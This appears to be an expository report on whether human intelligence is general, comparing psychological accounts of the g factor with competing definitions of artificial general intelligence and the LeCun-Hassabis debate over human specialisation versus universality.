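# Is human intelligence general, and could humans tell? What the human case shows about criteria for artificial general intelligence

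## What general intelligence means in people and in machines

General intelligence is the ability to handle or learn a wide range of different tasks. Psychologists have used the phrase for about a century to describe people. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have also used it to describe a machine they hope to build, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Neither use of the phrase specifies how wide the range of tasks must be. Most definitions of AGI avoid specifying it by using humans as the standard, so that a machine qualifies when it can do what people can do. This assumes that people have general intelligence. Few of the definitions include an argument for that assumption, and some prominent AI researchers reject it.

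### The g factor in psychology

In psychology, the idea of general intelligence rests on a pattern in test scores. Early in the twentieth century, the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. People who are better than their peers at reasoning also tend to be better at vocabulary, spatial puzzles and spotting patterns, even though these tasks seem to have little in common. According to *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), Spearman named this pattern the g factor, with g standing for general intelligence, and he and his followers took it as evidence of one very general mental ability that contributes to all the others.

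Psychologists measure g with factor analysis. The method starts from a table of correlations between every pair of tests and looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, the factors, that would reproduce the table. In the simplest case there is a single factor, and a person's standardised score on test *i* is

score*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × g + e*ᵢ*

Here g is the person's position on the common factor, e*ᵢ* is whatever is peculiar to that test (including luck on the day), and λ*ᵢ*, the test's loading, measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests must equal the product of their loadings. Suppose that pattern puzzles have a loading of 0.8, vocabulary 0.7 and recall of digits 0.5. The three correlations should then be 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. In practice, an analyst starts with the correlations in the data and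 finds the loadings that fit them best. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in scores that the factor accounts for, so in this invented example g would explain 64% of the differences on the puzzles and 25% on digit recall. Real batteries of tests usually need further factors, and many psychologists now accept a hierarchy with g at the top and more specialised abilities, such as musical sense, below it.

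The g factor describes differences between people. Adding the same number of points to everyone's score would leave the correlations unchanged, and a population of identical geniuses would have no g factor, so g does not measure how well people perform in absolute terms. It also does not measure how many kinds of task they can do, because a task that everyone does perfectly, or that everyone fails, produces no differences in scores and therefore no correlations. A species that could do only twelve things would still have a strong g factor if individuals who were good at one of them tended to be good at the others.

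A person with a high g, then, tends to do better than other people across many tests, but this doesn't mean that this person, or any person, can do every task. IQ has the same limitation. Legg and Hutter point out that an IQ score by definition compares someone with a larger group, so they wanted an absolute measure for machines.

### Where the term AGI came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" was in a paper about future arms races and had little to do with psychology. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, the physicist Mark Gubrud (1997) used the term for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. These systems did not have to be conscious. Gubrud also doubted that they would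 remain only as capable as people for long, because a machine that reproduced human intelligence would not get tired or distracted, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling.

The term did not spread from there. According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, Shane Legg (of Legg and Hutter), who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was preparing. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, describes a discussion among several contributors, including Legg, and credits the book and a conference series that began in 2006 with making the term common. The book's definition required a system to handle many sorts of complex problems in many settings, to be able to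 learn to deal with problems that were unknown to it when it was built, and to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding".

Goertzel adds that the term appealed partly because it echoed the g factor. The similarity is misleading, because Goertzel and his colleagues wanted machines that could handle many kinds of tasks, whereas g is used to rank people against one another.

### General, human-level, universal, superhuman

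People who use the term AGI often confuse four ideas that do not always apply together. *General* refers to the range of tasks a system can do. *Human-level* describes a machine that performs as well as people on human tasks, whether or not humans themselves count as general. *Universal* intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is the ability to act well across all computable environments, meaning every situation whose workings a computer program could in principle describe. *Superhuman* means better than any human, at one task or at many.

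Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that the level of an intelligence is separate from its generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were general on this view, although they could barely put a sentence together. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, holds that range is enough, and in 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued that the LLMs of that year were already AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues disagreed in the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023). They held that a system that can write code or do mathematics but makes frequent mistakes is not yet good enough, however many subjects it covers.

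Other writers set a much higher standard. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several definitions, including one that reserves the term for an AI that performs all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans", which no human has ever done.

Goertzel thinks the human level has no special standing, and told Musser that it is "an arbitrary point". He also finds the phrase "human-level" confusing, because computers already multiply large numbers far better than people do, so a machine that at least matched people in every respect would greatly exceed them in some. He prefers "human-capable", for a system at least as intelligent as people in each significant dimension of human intelligence. He reports broad agreement that humans do not have unlimited generality and that no real machine will, because both have finite time and memory.

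The interesting disagreements are about how much range, short of universality, an intelligence needs to count as general. If "general" meant "universal", neither humans nor any machine that anyone could build would qualify, while if it meant "human-level", humans would qualify by definition and there would be nothing to investigate.

### Five definitions, and which humans they mean

Besides Legg and Hutter's definition and the levels of Morris and colleagues, three other definitions matter for the rest of this report. The first is in the charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the second in an interview published by CMSWire. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes the third, along with a scoring scheme.

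| Source | Wording | Mentions humans? | Which humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" | No | None |
| OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Yes | Unspecified |
| Hassabis, in CMSWire | "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can" | Yes | The whole species |
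| Morris and colleagues | "Competent AGI" is "at least at the 50th percentile for skilled adult humans on most cognitive tasks" | Yes | The average of those who have each skill |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | An AI at least equal to "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | Yes | One person |

Unlike the other definitions, Legg and Hutter's defines intelligence in general and sets no threshold for AGI. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call its mathematical version "non-anthropocentric". But Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others, mostly written with people in mind, and kept what these had in common: an individual, a goal, and surroundings that the individual does not fully know in advance.

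Hendrycks and colleagues go furthest in the other direction. They call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence" and test machines on the abilities that psychologists measure in people. Their standard is a single educated adult, and they explicitly rule out a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know and can do. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed mainly through a century of factor analysis. The list therefore partly shares the limitation of g, because factor analysis finds the dimensions along which people differ. It would not detect a mental ability that all people shared equally or all lacked.

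Hassabis's definition requires much more. In the same interview he stressed that he meant "all" the capabilities, up to the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. Heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he named Einstein, Picasso and Mozart. No one person has ever had all those gifts. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him as telling a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that his definition had never changed.

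Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the skill in question, so they would judge its written English only against people who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group therefore changes with each task. An ordinary adult, who speaks a language or two and has learned one trade, would not belong to that group for many tasks. Whether such a person would count as a "Competent" general intelligence depends on the list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues leave to a future benchmark. Of the levels above "Competent", the fourth requires the 99th percentile of skilled adults and the fifth requires a system to outperform all humans, in the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints.

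The levels grade performance finely but classify range only as "narrow" or "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have criticised this and proposed five degrees of generality instead. The criticism matters for the human case because human intelligence may be more general than a chimpanzee's but less general than is conceivable, which a two-way choice cannot express.

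Burnell and colleagues use a broader comparison group, a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. They would score people and machines on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They write that scoring above the median on all ten shows that a system can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the ten medians together describe a composite "average human", and few people would exceed it on every faculty. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. People's scores do correlate, as Spearman found, but even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, with scores following the usual bell curve, only one person in eleven would be above all ten medians.

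OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which humans a machine must outperform at "most economically valuable work". No one person does most of that work, so the comparison can hardly be with a single individual. It might be with the typical worker in each occupation, or with the best. Morris and colleagues assume the best, and place OpenAI's threshold at their fourth level.

A competent adult, such as a hospital nurse, meets the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues more or less by definition. She fails Hassabis's test, and she fails OpenAI's because she does not outperform other people at most jobs. Legg and Hutter would give her a score without judging whether she is generally intelligent. Three of these definitions use "humans" or "adult" as a familiar reference point, yet they give different results for the same ordinary person.

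### The claims of September 2026

These differences now have practical consequences. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said afterwards that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which quotes both men, notes that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI had not recently defined AGI either. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without saying what AGI is.

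Without a criterion, nobody can show whether Huang and Brockman are right. On Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view, AGI arrived about three years before Huang and Brockman said it had. On Hassabis's view, they would have to show a machine with the creative range of the entire human species. The answer can also have financial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement under which Microsoft keeps some of its rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. An independent panel of experts must verify any such declaration, and it would also have to choose a criterion.

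Behind that choice lie three questions that people tend to answer all at once.

Hassabis and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, have publicly disagreed about whether human intelligence is general. The answer depends on which tasks count and whether a person must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them.

People use their own minds to judge the scope of those minds. An agent that listed its own failures would leave out its blind spots, which are the kinds of task that it cannot do and does not notice that it cannot do. One can therefore believe that humans are general and still doubt that they could ever establish it.

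If humans turn out to be specialised, people who define artificial general intelligence by comparison with humans can either drop the word "general" or choose another standard. If humans are general, they still have to decide whether a machine must match one person, the average person or all people together.

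## The view that human intelligence is specialised and only seems general

LeCun has objected to the term AGI for years because he thinks it wrongly implies that human intelligence is general. In an interview from 2020 or earlier, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he called human intelligence "very, very specialized". According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he told a Paris conference in February 2025 that Meta, then his employer, preferred the name "Advanced Machine Intelligence" for this reason. By December 2025 he was blunter. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's sense of being general is "simply an illusion".

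Two papers develop this view. Yampolskiy (2020) set out to prove in *Human ≠ AGI* that humans are not general intelligences. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI researchers should give up generality as a goal. They grant that humans can do, or quickly learn, "a wide range of incredible things", but deny that this range is wide compared with all the tasks there are.

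Goldfeder and colleagues also separate two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an average educated adult can plan, walk, handle objects, reason abstractly and understand what they see. The second is that humans as a species can train for medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing or chess. Both reasons are circular, they argue, because people take their idea of general ability from what humans can do and then observe that humans fit it perfectly.

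### The blind-spot argument

If humans are so specialised, someone has to explain why they don't notice. LeCun's explanation in the podcast is that "we can't imagine tasks that are outside of our comprehension". Yampolskiy adds that people call tasks easy when they come naturally, like walking, and hard when they take talent and effort, like playing the violin. Tasks that are impossible for humans hardly figure in this scheme, because people mostly don't know about them or don't think they matter. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

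1. People judge how general they are by considering the tasks they can think of.
2. The tasks they can think of are mostly tasks that people can do.
3. They would therefore seem general to themselves even if most tasks were beyond them.
4. So the fact that humans seem general to themselves is no evidence that they are.

LeCun illustrates this with a container of gas. A physicist describes the gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, which is a tiny amount of information compared with the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists call what they don't know about the gas its entropy. LeCun thinks it very possible that the molecules move in a strongly structured way that people are "not wired to perceive" and so would see as noise.

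Intelligence tests don't correct for the problem. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that test designers include only tasks that humans can perform.

Even if every step is sound, the argument only removes a reason to believe that humans are general, without giving any reason to believe that they are specialised. A mind that could do everything would also find that it could do every task it thought of. LeCun and his allies therefore need separate evidence that many tasks are beyond humans, and they offer several kinds.

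### The optic nerve and the count of possible functions

About a million nerve fibres run from each human eye to the brain. LeCun imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres into a fixed random order. Every signal still arrives, so the brain receives as much information as before. But neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to nearby neurons. This normally works well, because neighbouring points in the world produce signals at neighbouring places in the cortex. After the shuffle, signals from two neighbouring points would arrive far apart, at neurons with no connection between them. LeCun concludes that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

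Nobody has tried this, and LeCun calls it only a "quasi-mathematical demonstration". It is persuasive about vision, because the shuffle changes only the arrangement that the cortex relies on. A learner with no built-in expectation about which signals belong together would do equally well with shuffled and unshuffled fibres, although it would probably need far more experience than a child needs for ordinary sight. Human vision is therefore specialised for a world in which nearby things are related. This case concerns only one part of the brain, so it cannot settle whether human reasoning is specialised to the same degree.

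LeCun's other argument from the optic nerve is a count. Suppose that each fibre is either on or off. Recognising a pattern then means answering yes or no to each possible combination of signals, and a rule that does this is called a Boolean function. Two fibres have four combinations, and since each can receive either answer there are 2^4, or 16, possible functions. Three fibres have eight combinations and 2^8, or 256, functions. A million fibres have 2^1,000,000 combinations, a number with about 301,030 digits, and the number of functions is 2 raised to *that* number. (In the interview LeCun gave the number of combinations as the number of functions, which greatly understates his own case.)

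A brain can implement only a tiny fraction of these functions. Suppose, generously, that it stores 10^16 bits, or about a hundred bits for each of some hundred trillion connections between its neurons. Those bits have at most 2^(10^16) different states, so the brain could implement at most that many functions. There are roughly 2^(10^301,030) functions in total, so the brain's share is indistinguishable from zero. This is why LeCun calls humans "ridiculously specialized".

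The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every finite machine. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could implement at most 2^(10^80) functions, and its share of the possible functions would also be indistinguishable from zero. LeCun can accept this, since he holds that no intelligence is general. But the count then provides no sense in which humans are narrow and something else might be broad. By this standard, a person and a pocket calculator are both extremely specialised, and the difference between them is negligible.

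Treating all these functions as tasks is also a problem, because most of them have no description much shorter than the full list of their answers, one for each combination of signals. Nobody could write down such a list, so nobody could set the task or check whether a machine had done it. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which raises a similar difficulty because it gives every conceivable problem equal weight.

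The same objection came up years earlier in a blog discussion. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong (2014) asked readers to imagine picking a complicated Turing machine (an abstract computer that follows a fixed table of rules) at random. He thought humans would be "pretty hopeless" at predicting what it would do. A commenter answered that nothing with limited computing power could predict it. Armstrong replied that humans rank fairly low on every measure of intelligence not built around them. Both could be right, but a low score means little without a comparison to how other finite systems would score.

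Hassabis holds that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only "a tiny sliver" of possible problems. Their reply is fair, but it applies equally to any machine they might recommend instead.

### Chess and Moravec's paradox

Comparisons between humans and existing machines are more informative. "Chess. We suck," LeCun said in the December 2025 podcast that The Decoder reported on. Playing well by calculation means searching widely through a branching tree of possible moves and replies, and human brains are too slow and have too little memory to do this. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. A program that plays far better than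 Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult to write, so they see nothing in chess itself that makes his level of play high. Hassabis responded that it is amazing humans invented chess at all.

Carlsen's case shows a limit on how well humans can play chess. He learned the game, as hundreds of millions of people could, so chess is within the human range if that range means the tasks people can learn. It falls outside only if an agent must also perform to some high standard. Goldfeder and colleagues add such a condition when they write that humans cannot adapt to many tasks "at a high level", but they don't say how high. Chess is not a blind spot either, because people have always known that they lose games. But before there were strong machines to compare with, they could have misjudged how good the best human play was. That kind of error matters because it may well affect other skills for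 which no better performer exists yet.

Chess is also part of a larger pattern called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Computers turned out to do tasks that people find hard, such as chess and calculus, far more easily than tasks that people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room. The usual explanation is that human ancestors had to move, see and deal with one another to survive, so natural selection improved those abilities over a very long time, whereas survival did not depend on skills such as long division.

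Yampolskiy quotes Moravec's comparison of human abilities to a landscape in which height stands for human competence. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Improving computers are like water slowly flooding the land from the bottom up.

Moravec's paradox is good evidence that human abilities are uneven and that the effort a task takes people is a poor guide to its difficulty. People who find chess more impressive than walking do so because of how human brains work, not because of the tasks themselves. But uneven abilities can still be broad. People can do every task in Moravec's landscape, including those in the lowlands.

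### Longest routes and retinal photographs

Better support for the view comes from tasks at which people do surprisingly badly. In the travelling salesperson problem, the aim is to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. Chollet, as Yampolskiy quotes him, reports that people do much worse when they have to find the longest route instead, even though the map and the number of possible routes are the same. They then do worse than one of the simplest methods, always going to the farthest point not yet visited. Chollet attributes this to inborn assumptions that suit some problems and not others. His other examples of tasks people do badly include multiplying ten-digit numbers, planning more than a few years ahead, and working in spaces of four or more dimensions.

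The longest-route result reveals a bias that few people would suspect in themselves but that is very easy to correct. Anyone who has read the description of the farthest-point method can apply it with a ruler and do as well as the method does. So the result is evidence against people's untrained intuition much more than against what they can learn.

Yampolskiy's strongest example is that a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, contains information about the patient's sex that specialists cannot see. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), ophthalmologists judging such photographs do no better than chance. Its table of earlier results includes an AUC of 0.97 for a neural network that Poplin and colleagues trained on 1,779,020 images. The AUC is the probability that the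 network correctly ranks a random pair of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

That figure is probably not typical. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated it. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 images from a mixed group of clinic patients and obtained an AUC of 0.80 for sex and an average error of 6.3 years for age. Even an AUC of 0.80 is far above guessing, on a task that people could not do although eye doctors look at these photographs as part of their job.

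Researchers then tried to identify what the networks had detected. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) describes an earlier study by the same group, which measured features that clinicians had already named, such as the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the colour around it. Women's optic discs were more oval, and their retinas had stronger green and blue. A simple statistical formula that combined the measurements reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. This is still some way from a doctor telling a patient's sex at a glance, because the classification relied on a formula. But people had defined the features, and they now knew some of the differences between men's and women's retinas.

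This history weakens the premise that people can only think of tasks they can do. Humans discovered and named every failure on the list. LeCun worked out the limits of the visual cortex from its wiring, experimenters tested people and found that they have trouble finding longest routes, and computer scientists found the information in retinas by training a network. Biologists learned about echolocation, another of Goldfeder and colleagues' examples, by studying other animals. A task that people know they can't do is no longer a blind spot, even if they never learn to do it. People are therefore only partly blind to their own limits, and LeCun's claim that they can't imagine tasks beyond their comprehension is too strong as he states it.

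A weaker claim still holds. The tasks that come to mind without special investigation overrepresent what humans do well, so anyone who judges human generality from them will probably judge it too high. The size of the error is unclear, because the number of failures found so far is only a minimum and gives no estimate of how many remain.

### Yampolskiy's definition and its consequences

Yampolskiy opens by imagining a company that claims to have built a human-level AI. A customer asks the AI to multiply 317 by 913 and to remember a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people would fail too. Since a machine can be human-level and still fall short of what people hoped for from AGI, Yampolskiy wants a definition that distinguishes human-level AI from AGI. He calls an agent general if it can learn "anything another agent can learn".

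By that definition, if any other agent can learn something that no human can, humans are not general. They have only what Yampolskiy calls limited domain generality, as do dolphins, elephants and mice, whose learnable skills only partly overlap with those of humans. His list of tasks beyond unaided humans includes reconstructing a face from a voice recording and working out a password from the sound of typing.

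It is difficult to prove that people could never learn something. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how quickly a person could complete the necessary training and showing that it would still take longer than a 120-year life. His own retinal example does not obviously pass this test. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of Poplin and colleagues' 1.8 million images, for eight hours a day, would finish in about 620 days. Ten passes through the set would take seventeen years. No one has spent years trying, so it is unknown whether a person would learn the task that way, but a shortage of time does not rule it out.

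An AGI in Yampolskiy's sense could learn anything that can be learned, so it would have the abilities of every specialised AI and exceed those of every human. This is also what people mean by superintelligence, so he treats the two as the same thing, with human-level AI at or below them. He concludes that the long-running debate about how fast AI would go from AGI to superintelligence "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions", where a hard takeoff is a very sudden jump.

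People who argue about takeoff want to know how long a machine that matches humans would need to surpass them by a wide margin. Under Yampolskiy's definitions, this becomes a question about the time between human-level AI and AGI, but the definitions don't help answer it.

His definition is also impossible for any computer program to satisfy if "another agent" means any possible agent. For any program that learns to predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program will be wrong every time, yet a different program that happens to try the rule for generating this sequence as its first guess will learn it at once. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the No Free Lunch theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. That would not help here, because a collection of algorithms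 with a method for choosing among them is itself one program, so there is a sequence that defeats it in the same way.

The definition becomes attainable if "another agent" means only agents that exist. But then whether humans are general depends on which other agents exist. If every animal and machine that can learn something humans cannot were to vanish, humans would become general without having changed.

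### Three tests for definitions, and a replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues focus more on what the field should aim for than on proving that humans fall short of generality. They sort existing definitions of artificial general intelligence by whether a system must already be able to do its tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether those tasks are all tasks, all important ones, all human ones, or the important human ones. They then test whether each definition is feasible (someone could in theory build what it describes), consistent (if it claims generality, what it describes really is general), and assessable (there is a clear way to measure progress).

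Goldfeder and colleagues find a fault in every definition in their table. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because it covers every computable environment and no system with finite resources could do well in so many. The standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, a well-educated adult, is not consistent, because Goldfeder and colleagues deny that such an adult is general. They consider OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, not assessable, because the list of jobs to test never stops growing.

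Some of these verdicts are open to challenge. Legg and Hutter offer a scale with no pass mark, so a finite system can have a score on it without doing well everywhere. The charge of inconsistency works only if "general" has to mean something close to "universal", and in ordinary speech it doesn't. A general practitioner, for example, has a wide range but isn't expected to perform brain surgery. The table also mistakenly lists OpenAI's definition twice, once under OpenAI's name and once credited to Morris and colleagues, and it fails a different test each time. Goldfeder and colleagues say that a definition may fail in several ways and that they list only one, but the double entry suggests that they chose which one somewhat loosely.

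They expect the objection that this is only a dispute about a word. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of an entire field, and that the belief in human generality has led researchers to set themselves much too modest a goal, imitating humans.

Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. SAI is measured by how quickly the system learns something new. The system need not be good at everything at once, and they expect the best systems to be specialists. They reason that an agent that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have none left for any one of them. They think, for example, that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry.

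Armstrong had made a similar suggestion with invented numbers. He imagined minds with separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and measured a mind's power by multiplying the three. If minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all took the same effort to build, their powers would be 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, and the most uneven mind would be the most powerful. He offered this as a possibility and still believed that general intelligence could exist. The result depends entirely on how much effort each mind is assumed to take. Where tasks have something in common, learning one makes the next easier, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several related tasks can improve performance.

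SAI does not clearly pass the third test that Goldfeder and colleagues set. They fault OpenAI because its list of tasks keeps growing, yet "any task humans can do" is a longer list than "most economically valuable work". Measuring how fast a system learns is better than ticking off skills, but someone still has to choose what the system will be asked to learn, and it may learn one kind of task quickly and another very slowly. For tasks beyond human ability, the choice is supposed to depend on how useful they are. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined usefulness, and they leave others to choose between candidates such as economic value and what society agrees is important.

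## The view that humans are general because they can learn almost anything

Hassabis answered LeCun on the social network X in December 2025, calling him "just plain incorrect" and accusing him of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", as The Decoder reports. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, which is the practical lesson of the No Free Lunch theorem. But he considers a system general if it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and AI foundation models (the large models, including LLMs, behind most current AI products) as "approximate Turing Machines".

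Goldfeder and colleagues, who attribute the same argument to Elon Musk, deny confusing the two ideas. They think humans can neither act well in all computable environments nor adapt to every computable task.

Hassabis also pointed out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is a problem for Goldfeder and colleagues' view that people adapt superbly only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". If that range includes designing jet engines, it hardly restricts people, and if it doesn't, people have adapted to something outside it. Goldfeder and colleagues can still say that people do such things poorly compared with a possible machine, but, as with Carlsen's chess, that is a limit on how well people do things, not on the range of things they can do.

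### A person following rules on paper

Alan Turing based the Turing machine on a person doing calculations with pencil and paper. The machine has a strip of paper divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol, and it reads one square at a time. A fixed table of rules determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which rule it uses next.

Adding one to a binary number, which uses only the digits 0 and 1, takes three rules. A person starts at the rightmost digit.

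- If the digit is 1, change it to 0, move one square to the left and apply the rules again.
- If the digit is 0, change it to 1 and stop.
- If the square is empty, write 1 and stop.

Starting from 1011, which is eleven, the person changes the last two 1s to 0s, reaches the 0, changes it to 1 and stops. The strip now reads 1100, which is twelve. The person doesn't have to know that the marks stand for numbers.

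Longer tables can multiply, sort names or play chess. Turing discovered that a single fixed table can carry out the rules of any other. Someone writes the other machine's rules on the strip, next to its data, and the fixed table contains the steps for looking up those rules and applying them. A system that can do this is Turing-complete. Each step only involves reading a symbol, looking up a rule, writing and moving, so an ordinary adult with unlimited paper, time and patience is Turing-complete too.

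A person with paper can carry out any computation that a computer can. Human generality does not depend on whether a computer can do everything that a person can.

To produce one word or piece of a word, a very large language model performs roughly a trillion multiplications. A person working this way, doing one multiplication every ten seconds without sleeping, would need about 317,000 years. A reply of 500 such pieces would take about 158 million years. The numbers that make up the model would fill 200 million pages at 5,000 to a page. A person who made one mistake in a million multiplications would make a million mistakes per piece. If eight billion people could divide the work perfectly, they would need about 21 minutes for each piece.

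### What "in principle" is worth

Goldfeder and colleagues point to the limits of real brains and also consider it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing-complete. Their doubt is reasonable for an unaided brain, which can keep track of only a few symbols at once, but much less reasonable for a person with a notebook.

A simple pocket calculator can't sort a list of names however long it runs, because no sequence of its operations would do it. People can in principle do any computable task, so they don't have this kind of limit. They are limited by speed, memory, accuracy and patience, all of which tools can extend.

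But Turing-completeness is a very low standard. In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the physicist David Deutsch remarked that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. Manufacturers found it cheaper to program a general-purpose chip than to design a circuit just for washing machines. If Turing-completeness were enough for general intelligence, the washing machine would be generally intelligent. This test makes almost anything programmable look general, so it doesn't help much in comparing a person with a chimpanzee. Neither does LeCun's count of possible functions, which makes everything look extremely narrow.

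The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made a related objection in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* He thinks that much talk of general intelligence wrongly mixes whatever intelligence humans have with Turing's idea of universal computation. He suggests that, on a natural reading of Turing, intelligence means behaving in ways that suit the circumstances, which includes acting in time. A universal machine that imitates another machine usually runs far more slowly than the original, so it could well be less intelligent. He adds that the intelligence may belong to the program the universal machine follows, not to the machine itself.

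Suppose, for example, that a chess program examines a hundred million positions before each move, and that a person could work through one position by hand in ten minutes. That person could play exactly as well as the program, and so beat Magnus Carlsen, but each move would take 1,900 years. It would be odd to call that person good at chess. They also wouldn't have learned anything about chess, since they could follow the program's instructions without knowing what game they were playing.

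Hassabis claimed that a brain could *learn* anything computable, which is a much stronger claim than that it could follow any rules it was given. Taken literally, the stronger claim is false for every Turing machine. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence, there is a computable sequence for which every prediction is wrong, however much time, memory and data the program has. If a brain is a Turing machine, there is such a sequence for each brain.

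This exception is contrived, because generating the sequence requires running a copy of the learner to find out what it will predict next. Such sequences are probably rare in nature. So people might still be able to learn *almost* anything that matters, but their ability to follow rules on paper is no evidence of that.

Hassabis seems to require more than Turing-completeness for general intelligence. He called foundation models approximate Turing machines, but a month later, in January 2026, he told an audience in Davos that today's AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Both statements can be true only if an approximate Turing machine can fall far short of general intelligence. His better evidence that people are general is therefore what they have learned and invented.

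### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, goes further than Hassabis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can come to understand anything that anyone could explain. The claim covers future machines and extraterrestrials as well as humans. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes him as saying "there can be only one type of person".

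According to *Book Review*, a summary of the book, he thinks a good explanation accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. The story that winter comes because a goddess is grieving is easy to vary, since an angry god or a sleeping giant would explain winter equally well. Nobody can freely change the details of an explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis, because the same tilt has to produce summer in the southern hemisphere at the same time.

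In *David Deutsch*, Deutsch tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the brain's hardware and software should be considered separately. He argues that the hardware is Turing-complete, so its only limits are speed and memory. If somebody builds a faster machine, people can use it, or the same technology, to speed up their own thinking. To people who suspect that a mind might need special hardware for love or mathematical insight, Deutsch replies that any such part would affect the rest of the brain through electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it.

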